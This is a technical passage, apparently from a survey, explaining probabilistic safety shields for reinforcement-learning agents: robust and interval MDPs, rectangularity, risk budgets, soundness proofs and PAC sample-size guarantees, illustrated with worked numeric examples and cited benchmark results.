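Finding the worst probabilities takes little more time than sorting the next states. Wu and Koutsoukos proved that the whole calculation of the probability of eventually reaching a set of states takes a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, have since proved a stronger result for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. If the discount is fixed, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the model, not on how many digits its probabilities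 have. Their result does not directly cover the undiscounted probability of harm that a veto computes.

As with ordinary MDPs, a program that repeats the backward step can also stop too early and understate the danger. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with this by running the worst-case step on a lower and an upper estimate at the same time, so the answer lies between them.

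Designers do this with a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a stated property. Two widely used ones, PRISM and Storm, support interval MDPs. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains how to query the best and worst cases. For a veto, the query "minmax" gives the lowest crash probability the agent can achieve under the worst probabilities in the intervals, and "minmin" gives the lowest it can achieve under the best ones.

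Other uncertainty sets have less software support. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) used PRISM for its experiments on interval MDPs but needed a custom program for a richer kind of robust MDP.

### Worst cases that fit no plausible world

Intervals don't capture how probabilities are related. Suppose a drone flies past a pillar on its left and then one on its right. The wind blows mainly from one side, but nobody knows which. Gusts push the drone into the left pillar with probability 10% and into the right one with probability 2%, or the other way round. The total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8% in either case. But an interval MDP records only that each risk is between 2% and 10%. Its worst case is 10% for both pillars, which makes the total risk 19%. With a limit of 15%, the veto would block the flight, although the risk is acceptable whichever way the wind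 blows.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) makes this objection with a similar example, in which wind may push a drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. Even unrelated errors are unlikely to all be bad at once. If each of ten independent probabilities has a 5% chance of being near the dangerous end of its interval, there is about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten are.

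Intervals can also allow impossible combinations within a single action. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) considers a system with two independent parts. Suppose these are two machines, and the first fails with probability between 20% and 60% and the second with probability between 10% and 30%. A program can multiply these bounds to get an interval for each of the four joint outcomes, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes for models built from several modules. One set of probabilities that fits all four intervals gives 18% for both machines failing and 24% for only the second failing. The second machine would then fail 42% of the time, above its upper bound of 30%.

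The usual reply is that an overly large set of models still gives a safe answer. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that adding impossible models can only make the worst case worse, so the guarantee still holds for every model in the original set. The veto may overestimate the risk but will not underestimate it. In the pillar example, it blocks an acceptable flight but causes no crash, provided the fallback is safe.

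A second reply is that accounting for the connections can take a lot of computation. The worst-case procedure is fast because it assumes each state and action can be treated separately. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard without any such assumption, but also that the assumption can make policies too conservative.

Rickard and colleagues measured the effect on a drone problem with three wind conditions. They drew 200 possible models and compared two ways of handling the uncertainty. The first built an interval for each transition probability from its lowest and highest values in the 200 models. The second looked for a policy that did well in all 200, without mixing probabilities from different models. The table shows the worst-case chance of completing the task that each method could guarantee.

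| Wind condition | Intervals | Whole models |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| Negative *x* direction | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Positive *y* direction | 5.0% | 44.4% |

The interval method guaranteed less than half the performance that the whole-model method did, but its guarantees were more reliable. When Rickard and colleagues sampled new models, the whole-model policies fell short of the guaranteed figure in 7% to 10% of them, compared with at most 1.5% for the interval policies. The interval method also took about four minutes or less per condition, while the whole-model method took 16 to 26 hours.

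The loss depends heavily on the problem. On two small versions of a consensus protocol, in which several processes must agree on a value, both methods gave the same guaranteed figures to three decimal places.

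## Robust models with richer uncertainty sets and a risk budget

An interval MDP limits each probability separately, so its worst case can be an implausible combination of probabilities. A robust MDP allows any set of next-state distributions, so a designer can choose one that fits the data or the physics better. The veto also needs a risk budget, because a better set makes each risk estimate more accurate but does not stop an agent from taking many small risks that add up.

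### A game against an adversary

Researchers describe a robust MDP as a game. The agent picks an action, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the uncertainty set for that state and action, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. The adversary represents lack of knowledge. The worst-case risk of a state is the lowest chance of harm that the agent can achieve while the adversary tries to raise it.

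The robust Bellman operator is the backward step used for interval MDPs, extended to sets of any kind. It takes a list of risk figures β, one for each state, and returns a new list:

new figure for *s* = 1 if *s* is harmful; otherwise the smallest value, over actions *a*, of the largest value, over distributions *p* in the set for *s* and *a*, of the sum, over next states *s′*, of *p*(*s′*) × β(*s′*)

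A program applies the operator once per step of the horizon. For an unlimited horizon, the worst-case risks are the smallest list that the operator leaves unchanged.

The operator can also be used to check a list of guessed risks, one for each state. If applying it raises none of them, each guess is at least as high as the worst-case risk in its state. Suppose the safest action in some state leads, in the worst case, to harm with probability 1%, back to the same state with probability 49% and to permanent safety with probability 50%. The exact worst-case risk is then about 1.96%. The operator turns a guess of 3% into 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.03 = 2.47%, which is lower, so 3% is a valid upper bound. It turns a guess of 1% into 1.49%, which is higher, so 1% fails the check.

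In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities once from one that can change them at every step. The game against the first adversary seems hard to solve, so they solve the game against the second, whose worst case is at least as bad. If later costs are discounted, the difference between the two worst cases disappears as the horizon grows. A veto that limits the undiscounted probability of harm cannot rely on this result.

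### Sets other than intervals

The table defines four alternatives to intervals. In each, *f* lists the observed frequencies after an action, and *p* is a distribution the veto still treats as possible.

| Set | Condition on *p* |
|---|---|
| L1 ball | The absolute differences between *p* and *f* add up to at most a chosen radius |
| Likelihood region | The sum of *f* × log(*f* / *p*) is at most a chosen radius |
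| Relative-entropy ball | The sum of *p* × log(*p* / *q*) is at most a chosen radius, where *q* is a reference distribution |
| Scenario list | *p* is one of *K* listed distributions |

Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. One reason is that many observed frequencies are unlikely to be too low at once. Suppose an action has ten harmful outcomes, each with an observed frequency of 1% and an interval from 0 to 2%. Under the intervals, the worst-case probability of harm is 20%. An L1 ball with a radius of 0.06 lets the adversary move at most 3 percentage points of probability from safe outcomes to harmful ones, so the worst case is 13%.

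However, the adversary can also put all 3 points on a single outcome. If only one of the ten outcomes is harmful, the L1 ball gives a worst case of 4%, compared with 2% for the intervals. L1 balls therefore work better when harm can happen in many ways than when it comes from one rare event.

The likelihood region contains the distributions under which the observed data are not too improbable. The sum that defines it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The region is stricter about rare events than an L1 ball, which treats an error of 3 percentage points the same whether the event is rare or common. After 1 accident in 100 tries, a rate of 4% makes the data about a fifth as probable as a rate of 1% does. After 50 accidents in 100 tries, a rate of 53% makes the data 84% as probable as a rate of 50% does.

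The relative-entropy ball swaps the two distributions in the likelihood region's formula, which matters when the data contain no crashes. In a likelihood region with a radius of 0.03, a crash that does not appear in the data can still have a probability of up to about 3%. In a relative-entropy ball, any outcome with zero probability under the reference distribution has zero probability throughout the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui require a reference that gives every outcome some probability, so raw frequencies cannot serve as the reference if any of them is zero.

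These sets add little computing time. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact method for L1 balls, with a running time that grows slightly faster than the size of the problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui find the worst distribution in each of the two divergence sets by searching for a single number. A scenario list multiplies the computing time by *K*.

The sets can also carry a statistical guarantee. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen confidence. They compute the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With at least the same confidence, the policy's real performance will be no worse than its computed worst case.

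### Rectangularity

The backward calculation treats each state separately. It is correct if the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in other states, a condition called rectangularity. Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming* that the main results for ordinary MDPs carry over to robust ones under this condition. Iyengar describes rectangularity as a kind of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate.

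The assumption is poor when one unknown quantity affects several states, as the wind did with the two pillars. Suppose a plan has two steps and depends on an unknown number *x* between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance of harm is *x*/10 at the first step and (0.4 − *x*)/10 at the second. If *x* is 0.1, the two risks are 1% and 3%, and the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or 3.97%. If *x* is 0.2, both risks are 2% and the total is 3.96%. The total is below 4% for every value of *x* in this range.

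A rectangular set lets the adversary use *x* = 0.3 at the first step and *x* = 0.1 at the second. Each step then has a 3% risk, for a total of 5.9%. With a 5% limit, the veto blocks a plan that is safe for every possible value of *x*. Replacing the intervals with L1 balls or likelihood regions does not fix this, because those sets also apply to one state at a time.

A weaker form of the condition, s-rectangularity, lets an uncertainty set link the actions within a state but not link different states. Suppose one of two actions has a 10% risk and the other has none, but nobody knows which is which. If the adversary can choose separately for each action, both have a worst-case risk of 10%. If it has to make one choice for the whole state, an agent that chooses between the actions with a fair coin toss has a risk of 5% either way. The best policy under s-rectangularity may therefore have to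 randomise.

With one unknown and a fixed plan, a designer could try many values of *x*, but the general problem is NP-hard. The best policy may also need to remember what has happened, because early outcomes can reveal the hidden parameter. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, gives an example in which the agent picks its first action at random, learns from the result which action works, and uses that action from then on. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that, without rectangularity, there is no robust Bellman operator that converges steadily to the solution when applied repeatedly.

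Some researchers allow limited links between states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2023) makes each transition probability a linear function of uncertain factors that states can share. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also covers models that link only some states. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) enlarges the state so that the calculation can track the links. In the two-step example, if *x* could take only three values, the program could record which one the adversary used at the first step and hold the adversary to it at the second.

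### Why a veto has to remember past risk

In Könighofer and colleagues' row of states, the veto permitted each risk separately, but together the risks far exceeded the limit. The same can happen when an agent keeps returning to a single state. Suppose a robot can either work or stop. Stopping is harmless, while working has a 4% chance of causing harm and otherwise returns the robot to the same state. With a limit of 5%, the veto permits working every time, and after 20 rounds the chance of harm is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

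The probabilities in this example are exact, so no uncertainty set would prevent the problem.

A risk budget limits the total probability of harm. The veto starts with a budget of 5%. If the robot works once, it comes to harm with probability 4%, and with probability 96% it continues with some remaining budget *y*. The total must stay within the budget, so 0.04 + 0.96*y* can be at most 0.05, and *y* can be at most 1.04%. Working a second time would carry a 4% risk, which is more than *y* allows, so the veto blocks it. The veto could still let the robot work with a probability of 26%, because 26% of 4% is 1.04%, which would bring the total risk to about 5%.

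### The shield that carries a budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this budget with a robust MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the shield a memory, called a monitor, that stores the remaining budget and the state of a small automaton. The automaton handles rules about the order of events, such as "never enter the loading bay after the alarm". If the rule is only to avoid harmful states, the monitor needs to track little more than the budget.

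At each step, the agent proposes an action together with a budget for every possible next state. It may also randomise over several such proposals. The shield checks the following condition:

the average, over the agent's random choice, of the worst-case expected next budget ≤ the current budget

Each distribution *p* in the uncertainty set for the current state and action gives an expected next budget, which is the sum over next states *s′* of *p*(*s′*) × the budget proposed for *s′*. The worst-case expected next budget is the largest of these values. A distribution over proposals is admissible if it meets this condition.

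Suppose the current budget is 5% and an action takes a robot at random into the left or the right aisle of a warehouse. The robot needs to take risks only in the left aisle. If the probability of each aisle is exactly 50%, the agent can propose a budget of 10% for the left aisle and 0% for the right. If each probability is only known to be between 40% and 60%, the robot may enter the left aisle 60% of the time, so the budget for that aisle can be at most 8.3%.

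The agent also has to give each next state a budget of at least β(*s′*), an upper bound on the worst-case risk if it behaves as safely as possible from there. This rule guarantees that the agent always has at least one action its budget allows. The program finds β with the robust Bellman operator and checks it as described above.

It also gives a short argument that the shield is safe. A harmful state has a risk of 1, so the agent must give it a budget of 1. The expected budget cannot rise from one step to the next, whatever the adversary does. The chance of reaching a harmful state therefore cannot exceed the starting budget.

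The method extends the 2025 shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the safety-relevant probabilities are known. In that shield too, the agent chooses the next states' budgets, which the paper calls safety levels. The 2026 shield replaces the expected next budget with its worst case. It takes the worst case for each action separately, so it would assign a risk of 10%, not 5%, to the coin toss between two doubtful actions.

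### What soundness and optimality mean

A shield is sound if every policy that follows it keeps the chance of breaking the rule within the limit, whatever the adversary does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their 2026 shield is sound under two conditions. The part of the environment that matters for safety must have finitely many states, and β at the starting state must be no higher than the limit. If the sets are so wide that the second condition fails, the designer cannot build the shield. The guarantee holds in the real environment if the sets contain the true probabilities.

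A shield is optimal if it does not rule out good safe behaviour. For every safe policy, there must be a policy that follows the shield and earns at least as much reward. "Safe" here means safe under every model in the set, so the agent may still lose policies that would be safe in the real world. The proof needs further conditions:

- β at the starting state must be strictly below the limit.
- Rewards must be bounded.
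- If the shield sees only a simplified version of each state, each simplified history must correspond to a single full history. This holds automatically if the shield sees the full state.

If β is only an approximation, the agent may lose some reward. When the total reward is always between −*B* and *B*, the loss is at most 2*B*ε, where

ε = (largest error in β) / (largest error in β + limit − β at the starting state)

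Suppose the limit is 5%, β starts at 3% and the largest error in β is 0.1 percentage points. Then ε is 0.1/2.1, or 4.8%, and the agent may lose up to 9.5% of *B*. If β starts at 4.9% instead, ε is 50% and the agent may lose up to all of *B*. Calculating β more accurately reduces the loss, and calculating it exactly removes the loss.

A separate theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy in the real environment. Here the possible loss also depends on how far the models in the set are from the truth, and it shrinks to zero as the set narrows. For undiscounted rewards, the loss also depends on how long the agent may take to break the rule or become permanently safe. The paper's general bound on that time grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and the parameter representing the smallest probabilities set to 0.1, the bound is 100 billion steps. The theorem therefore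 shows that more data eventually removes the loss, but not how much data a designer would need in practice.

### Planned budgets and observed choices

The optimality of the 2026 design is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no veto can both keep an overall limit and leave every safe agent alone. The 2026 design gives the shield more information. In Heck and colleagues' example of two equally likely states, the shield observes only the agent's choices in the state that came up. In the 2026 design, the agent has to divide the risk budget between the states before either comes up. With a limit of 50%, it can propose 100% for one state and 0% for the other, so the shield also receives the risk allowance for the state that did not come up.

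The agent must therefore be able to plan its budgets. Most agents output only actions, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' implementation uses a heuristic to help choose the budgets. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists within the shield, but the agent may not find it.

The agent must also divide the budget before it knows the outcome. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can become unsafe if it adds permissions after every step instead of between episodes. In their example, such a shield could permit the harmful action in whichever state came up, which would make harm certain.

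Without declared budgets, a shield has to assume something about the situations that did not arise. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them, so it permits every safe policy but also some unsafe ones. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour, so it always stays within the limit. In their tests, this shield permitted no more than one that allows only the safest actions.

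Building a shield from logs of the agent's behaviour gives better results. The program starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds the logged choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and keeps a choice only if every policy that the enlarged shield permits is still safe. With enough data, the shield approaches a point where permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. The order of the log matters, because permitting an unhelpful risky choice early can use up the risk budget needed for a helpful one.

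### What a safe veto without memory has to block

A veto based only on the current state can also enforce an overall risk limit, but only if each action it permits is safe to repeat every time the agent returns to that state. In the robot example, a robot that works forever will almost surely come to harm, so this veto would have to forbid working, while the budget-carrying shield permits it once.

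Heck and colleagues measured this drawback in models with known probabilities. The table gives their results for an agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. The margin shield blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest action. Like the memoryless shield, it uses only the current state, but it does not check the total risk. The history-based shield is the one built from logs.

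| Environment | Risk with no shield | Margin shield: risk (actions allowed) | Safe memoryless shield: risk (actions allowed) | Safe history-based shield: risk (actions allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 12.5% (74%) | 12.5% (74%) | 12.5% (97%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 15.5% (92%) | 9.7% (91%) |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0% | 24.0% (100%) | 5.4% (24%) | 20.0% (66%) |
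| Drone, large grid | 91.2% | 13.9% (92%) | 0.0% (16%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The margin shield broke the limit in two of the four environments. Both safe shields stayed within it in all four, but in the drone tasks the memoryless one allowed far fewer actions. Memory made almost no difference in the power management task. A memoryless shield can also learn faster from logs, because it applies each permission to every visit to a state.

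Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, design a memoryless veto for models whose transition probabilities are known only to within intervals. Their permissive controller gives each state a fixed list of allowed actions. Any policy that picks one listed action for each state meets the requirement under every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals. They use an optimisation program to search for the lists with the most actions in total.

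In one example, a robot must reach its goal with at least 65% probability. It can take a fast route with an estimated 78% chance of success, or a slower route with two steps. The controller allows only the fast route if each estimated probability may be off by up to 10 percentage points, but allows both routes if the error is at most 5 points.

Huynh and colleagues tested the method in four domains, including aircraft collision avoidance and warehouse navigation. In states with a real choice of action, the controllers kept between 67% and nearly 100% of the actions, while a single robust policy keeps between 24% and 50%. Computing time depended more on the model's structure than on its size. The faster of their two formulations took about 3 seconds on a model with 113,036 states and 43 minutes on one with 567 states.

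The program normally counts all actions equally, so it may give up one valuable action to keep two useless ones. A designer can weight the actions differently but has to decide in advance which ones are worth the risk. With a budget, the agent makes that decision as it learns which actions earn the most reward.

The theorems for the 2026 shield cover any robust MDP with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action, such as an L1 ball or a likelihood region, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield only with intervals. They describe an earlier interval shield, which gradually expands each state's list of allowed actions, as sound but overly conservative. Both shields use intervals, so any advantage of the new one in these tests comes from the budget rather than a richer uncertainty set.

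## What a PAC guarantee promises and how many samples it costs

A robust veto keeps risk within the limit if its uncertainty set contains the true model. A PAC guarantee gives a minimum probability that a finite sample produces such a set. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Valiant's work on learning to classify examples. Researchers later extended it to MDPs.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses a standard definition of a PAC guarantee. A program takes a finite sample and computes an interval of width ε for an unknown value, such as the probability of a crash. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value. The answer is "approximately" correct because the interval has nonzero width, and "probably" correct because δ is not zero. For a veto,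 the unknown is the whole model, and δ bounds the probability that the uncertainty set does not contain it.

### Risk limit and confidence failure rate

A veto with a PAC guarantee can fail in two ways, and it is easy to confuse their probabilities. The risk limit *p* concerns chance in the world: even with a perfect model, the agent may come to harm with probability up to *p*. The confidence failure rate δ concerns the data: the sample may be so unrepresentative that the set misses the true model. Together they limit the overall chance of harm:

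1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true model, and the chance of harm is at most *p*.
2. With probability at most δ, the set misses the true model. The guarantee then says nothing about harm, which could be certain.
3. The overall chance of harm is therefore at most (1 − δ)*p* + δ.

If the risk limit and δ are both 5%, the bound is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05, or 9.75%. Lowering the risk limit to 0.001% while δ stays at 5% still leaves a bound of 5.001%, so a tiny risk limit helps little when δ is large. A designer who wants an overall bound of 5% could use a risk limit of 4.9% and a δ of 0.1%.

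The bound is pessimistic, since a set that narrowly misses the true model will usually understate the risk only a little. But the failures are correlated, because a misleading dataset affects every veto built from it.

### Turning counts into intervals

Take the earlier example of 2 accidents in 100 tries with a risk limit of 5%, and let δ be 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the observed frequency:

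margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2*N*) )

With *N* = 100, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 15.6%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is made for counts. Its upper end is the accident rate at which *k* or fewer accidents in *N* tries would have a probability of δ/2. Its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would have that probability. In terms of the beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

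lower end = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(*k*, *N* − *k* + 1), or 0 if *k* = 0

upper end = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(*k* + 1, *N* − *k*), or 1 if *k* = *N*

For 2 accidents in 100 tries, this gives an interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. A worst-case veto blocks the action with either interval, although the observed frequency of 2% is well under the limit.

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the event is rare or common, because it has to be wide enough for an event that happens half the time, when the observed frequency varies most. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that for such events the Clopper-Pearson interval reduces the number of samples by a factor of only about 1.3 on average. The saving is much larger for rare accidents. Meggendorfer et al. also warn against some popular intervals that do not reach the stated confidence for every true rate, such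 as the Wald interval, which is the observed frequency plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. After 100 tries without an accident, the Wald interval has a width of zero.

### Margin and model size

A model has many transitions, and the guarantee requires all their intervals to be right at once. The usual tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of each interval's probability of being wrong. To get an overall δ of 5% for 1,000 transitions, the program builds each interval with a δ of 0.005%.

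The table shows approximately how many times an action must be tried to bring the upper end of its interval down to a 5% limit.

| Interval | 2% observed, one transition | 2% observed, 1,000 transitions | 4% observed, one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2,050 | 5,890 | 18,400 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 250 | 750 | 1,850 |

The number of tries needed depends most on the margin between the observed rate and the limit. Under Hoeffding's formula, it grows with the inverse square of that margin, so an action observed at 4% needs nine times as many tries as one observed at 2%. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, so going from 1,000 transitions to a million raises it from 5,890 to about 9,700.

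A small δ requires relatively few extra samples for the same reason. Reducing it from 5% to one in a million roughly quadruples Hoeffding's count for a single transition. A designer who needs a lower overall bound should therefore reduce δ first, unless the risk limit is already the larger part of the bound.

These counts are for one action in one state, and the total grows with the number of such pairs. If the 1,000 transitions belong to 500 pairs, Hoeffding's formula requires about 2.9 million tries. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that guarantees based on interval MDPs became much more conservative in a larger grid world. Its alternative method computes a guarantee from complete runs, without a model, and that guarantee stayed close to the observed safety level. A veto could use this kind of method to check a finished policy, but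 would still need to estimate the risk of each proposed action.

The tries can also be dangerous, since an action with a 2% accident rate causes about 118 accidents in 5,890 tries. Designers therefore usually collect the data in a simulator, which helps only if the simulator matches the conditions in which the agent will work.

### Outcomes that never appeared

After 100 tries without an accident, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for the accident probability is 3.6%, so a veto with a 5% limit can allow the action. This works if the program's model includes the accident as a possible outcome and has an interval for its probability. Researchers call the setting a grey box if the program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, and a black box if it has to discover the transitions too.

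For a black box with an unlimited horizon, data alone are not enough for a PAC guarantee. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if each toss has any chance of heads, and 0 if heads is impossible. No finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. The problem is less severe with a finite horizon, because an extremely unlikely outcome then adds little risk.

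The standard solution is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that can happen at all. The chance of missing such a transition in *N* tries is then at most (1 − p_min)^*N*. Ashok and colleagues use this to calculate how many tries are enough:

*N* ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

If p_min is 0.001, it takes 2,995 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once. If p_min is 0.0001, it takes about 30,000.

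Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a different test, which adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition. This test can take much more data. If an action leads to each of two states half the time and p_min is 0.001, the sum is high enough only after about 3.8 million tries, even with a δ of 5% for each interval.

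The designer has to justify p_min from outside the data. Ashok and colleagues consider this a fairly light assumption, since chemists, for example, often know bounds on reaction rates. Kueffner and colleagues also quote the opposite argument, that for something like an error rate, an engineer may know which failures are possible without knowing how rare they are.

Knowing the possible transitions can make the estimate much more precise. Ashok and colleagues ran their program for up to 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks to estimate the probability of reaching a goal. Given the number of next states for each action, the program produced a final interval less than 1 percentage point wide on 15 benchmarks. Given only p_min, it produced an interval less than 10 points wide on six, and on five the interval still ran from 0 to 1. This was still an improvement on an earlier method, which would have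 needed longer than the age of the universe to make its first update on most of these benchmarks. The exact widths are less reliable because Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not divide δ properly.

### Checking growing data repeatedly

A veto that learns while it runs, like Brorholt and colleagues' shield, must recompute its intervals as data arrive. But the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson formulas hold for a sample size fixed in advance. If a program computes one interval after 100 tries and another after 200, each with a δ of 5%, the chance that at least one misses the true rate can reach 10%.

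With unlimited checks, the guarantee can fail completely. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for standard intervals and some true rates, an endless series of intervals will miss the true rate at least once with probability 1, even if δ is tiny. This is another form of the selection problem, because a program that keeps checking a dangerous action may approve it when the action's observed accident rate happens to be low.

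They found that most earlier work reused the full δ at every check, which invalidates its correctness proofs. But they could not find a case in which the Hoeffding-based programs reliably failed in practice, because Hoeffding intervals are so wide.

Ashok and colleagues' method avoids the error by halving δ at each check. An overall δ of 5% becomes 2.5% for the first check, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The guarantee holds, but if the program checks every 100 tries, δ falls so fast that Hoeffding's margin never drops below 5.9 percentage points. A veto with a 5% limit could then never allow the action, however safe it was. Doubling the amount of data before each new check solves this, as does reducing δ more slowly.

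A better solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to build it is to test every possible accident rate:

1. Give each candidate rate a score of 1.
2. Before each try, use the earlier data to predict the chance of an accident.
3. After the try, multiply each candidate's score by the probability that the prediction gave to what happened, divided by the probability under the candidate rate.
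4. Reject a candidate when its score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%.

The expected score for the true rate stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that this score has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The program can therefore check after every try and stop after any of them.

This test needs moderately more samples. In one version, which starts by treating all accident rates as equally likely, 12 accidents in 600 tries are enough to allow the action under a 5% limit. For a single Clopper-Pearson check, 5 accidents in 250 tries are enough.

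Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmarks. The best method tests whole next-state distributions and uses the result to bound the value directly, without a separate interval for each probability. On average, it needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while a corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' method needed 50 times as many. Part of the improvement came from using the latest estimates to decide where to sample next. The benchmarks only required estimating one probability from one starting state, so the reduction in samples may be smaller for a veto that must evaluate actions in many states.

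### Getting more from the same data

Some transitions do not affect the answer, so a program can leave them out when it divides δ. If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If the agent can reach the goal with certainty from some state, the exact probabilities of its other actions there make no difference. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined such shortcuts with better intervals and matched the standard method's precision on nine benchmarks with 2 to 134 times fewer samples. To estimate the probability of a crash in a Pac-Man model, they needed 99 samples instead of 1,560.

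A program can also pool data. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability in 100 places, and the robot has driven through each place 20 times. For a place with no slips so far, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 16.8%. If the robot slipped 40 times overall, the pooled data give an upper end of about 2.7% for every place. Pooling also leaves fewer intervals for the program to divide δ among. But if one of the places is icy, its slip probability could be well above the pooled upper end.

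Simple pooling requires identical probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends it to probabilities that depend on the same hidden quantities in different ways. In the paper's example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The rover's chance of getting a message through is a weighted sum of the channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on its position. Data from each position therefore limit the possible reliabilities, which narrows the interval at other positions, even ones the rover has never visited. The resulting set links different states, which makes the exact worst case hard to compute, so the method uses somewhat larger sets that are easier to handle and keep the guarantee.

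A third approach uses the independence of a system's parts. Ten machines that can each be working or broken have 1,024 joint states. If each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and that of a few neighbours, a program can learn a smaller set of probabilities for each machine separately. Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) found that this can reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude. As with pooling, the guarantee depends on the assumed structure being right.

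### Tests of a shield with a PAC guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their budget-carrying shield with intervals learned from data, on two variants of each of three environments. They used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and built Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. In media streaming, the agent must keep a buffer from running empty while limiting how often it uses a fast setting or, in the second variant, how high a danger level rises. In the colour bomb grid world, it must avoid bombs or, in the stricter variant, reach a medic soon after hitting one. In Pac-Man, it collects coins while avoiding a ghost.

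| Environment | States in the shield's model | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming, danger level | 2,222 | 50% |
| Colour bomb | 225 | 50% |
| Colour bomb, medic rule | 4,950 | 1% |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 5% |
| Pac-Man, slippery | 4,624 | 50% |

They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and one used maximum-likelihood estimates. The other two used probability intervals. One of these was given the possible transitions, while the other was given only a minimum transition probability and had to discover which transitions were possible.

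Unlike the maximum-likelihood shield, both interval shields kept the observed rate of safe episodes above the required level in every environment where the program could build them. They earned less reward when data were scarce, but their reward came close to that of the shield with full knowledge as the number of samples grew.

With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for the program to build a shield, as in slippery Pac-Man. The colour bomb grid shows how this can happen. It has 225 states, five actions and at most five next states for each action, or up to 5,625 transitions. If the program divides a δ of 5% among them, then after ten tries without hitting a bomb, the interval for the chance of hitting one still extends to about 71%. The shield that had to discover the transitions also needed a minimum number of samples before the program could build it. At 20,000 samples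 for each action in each state, even this small grid requires 22.5 million samples.

The tests were too small to confirm the guarantee. Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking the medic rule, five times the limit, would get through 45 episodes without a violation about 10% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% would take 299 episodes without a violation. The 95% confidence level also raises the overall bound for this rule from 1% to 5.95%.

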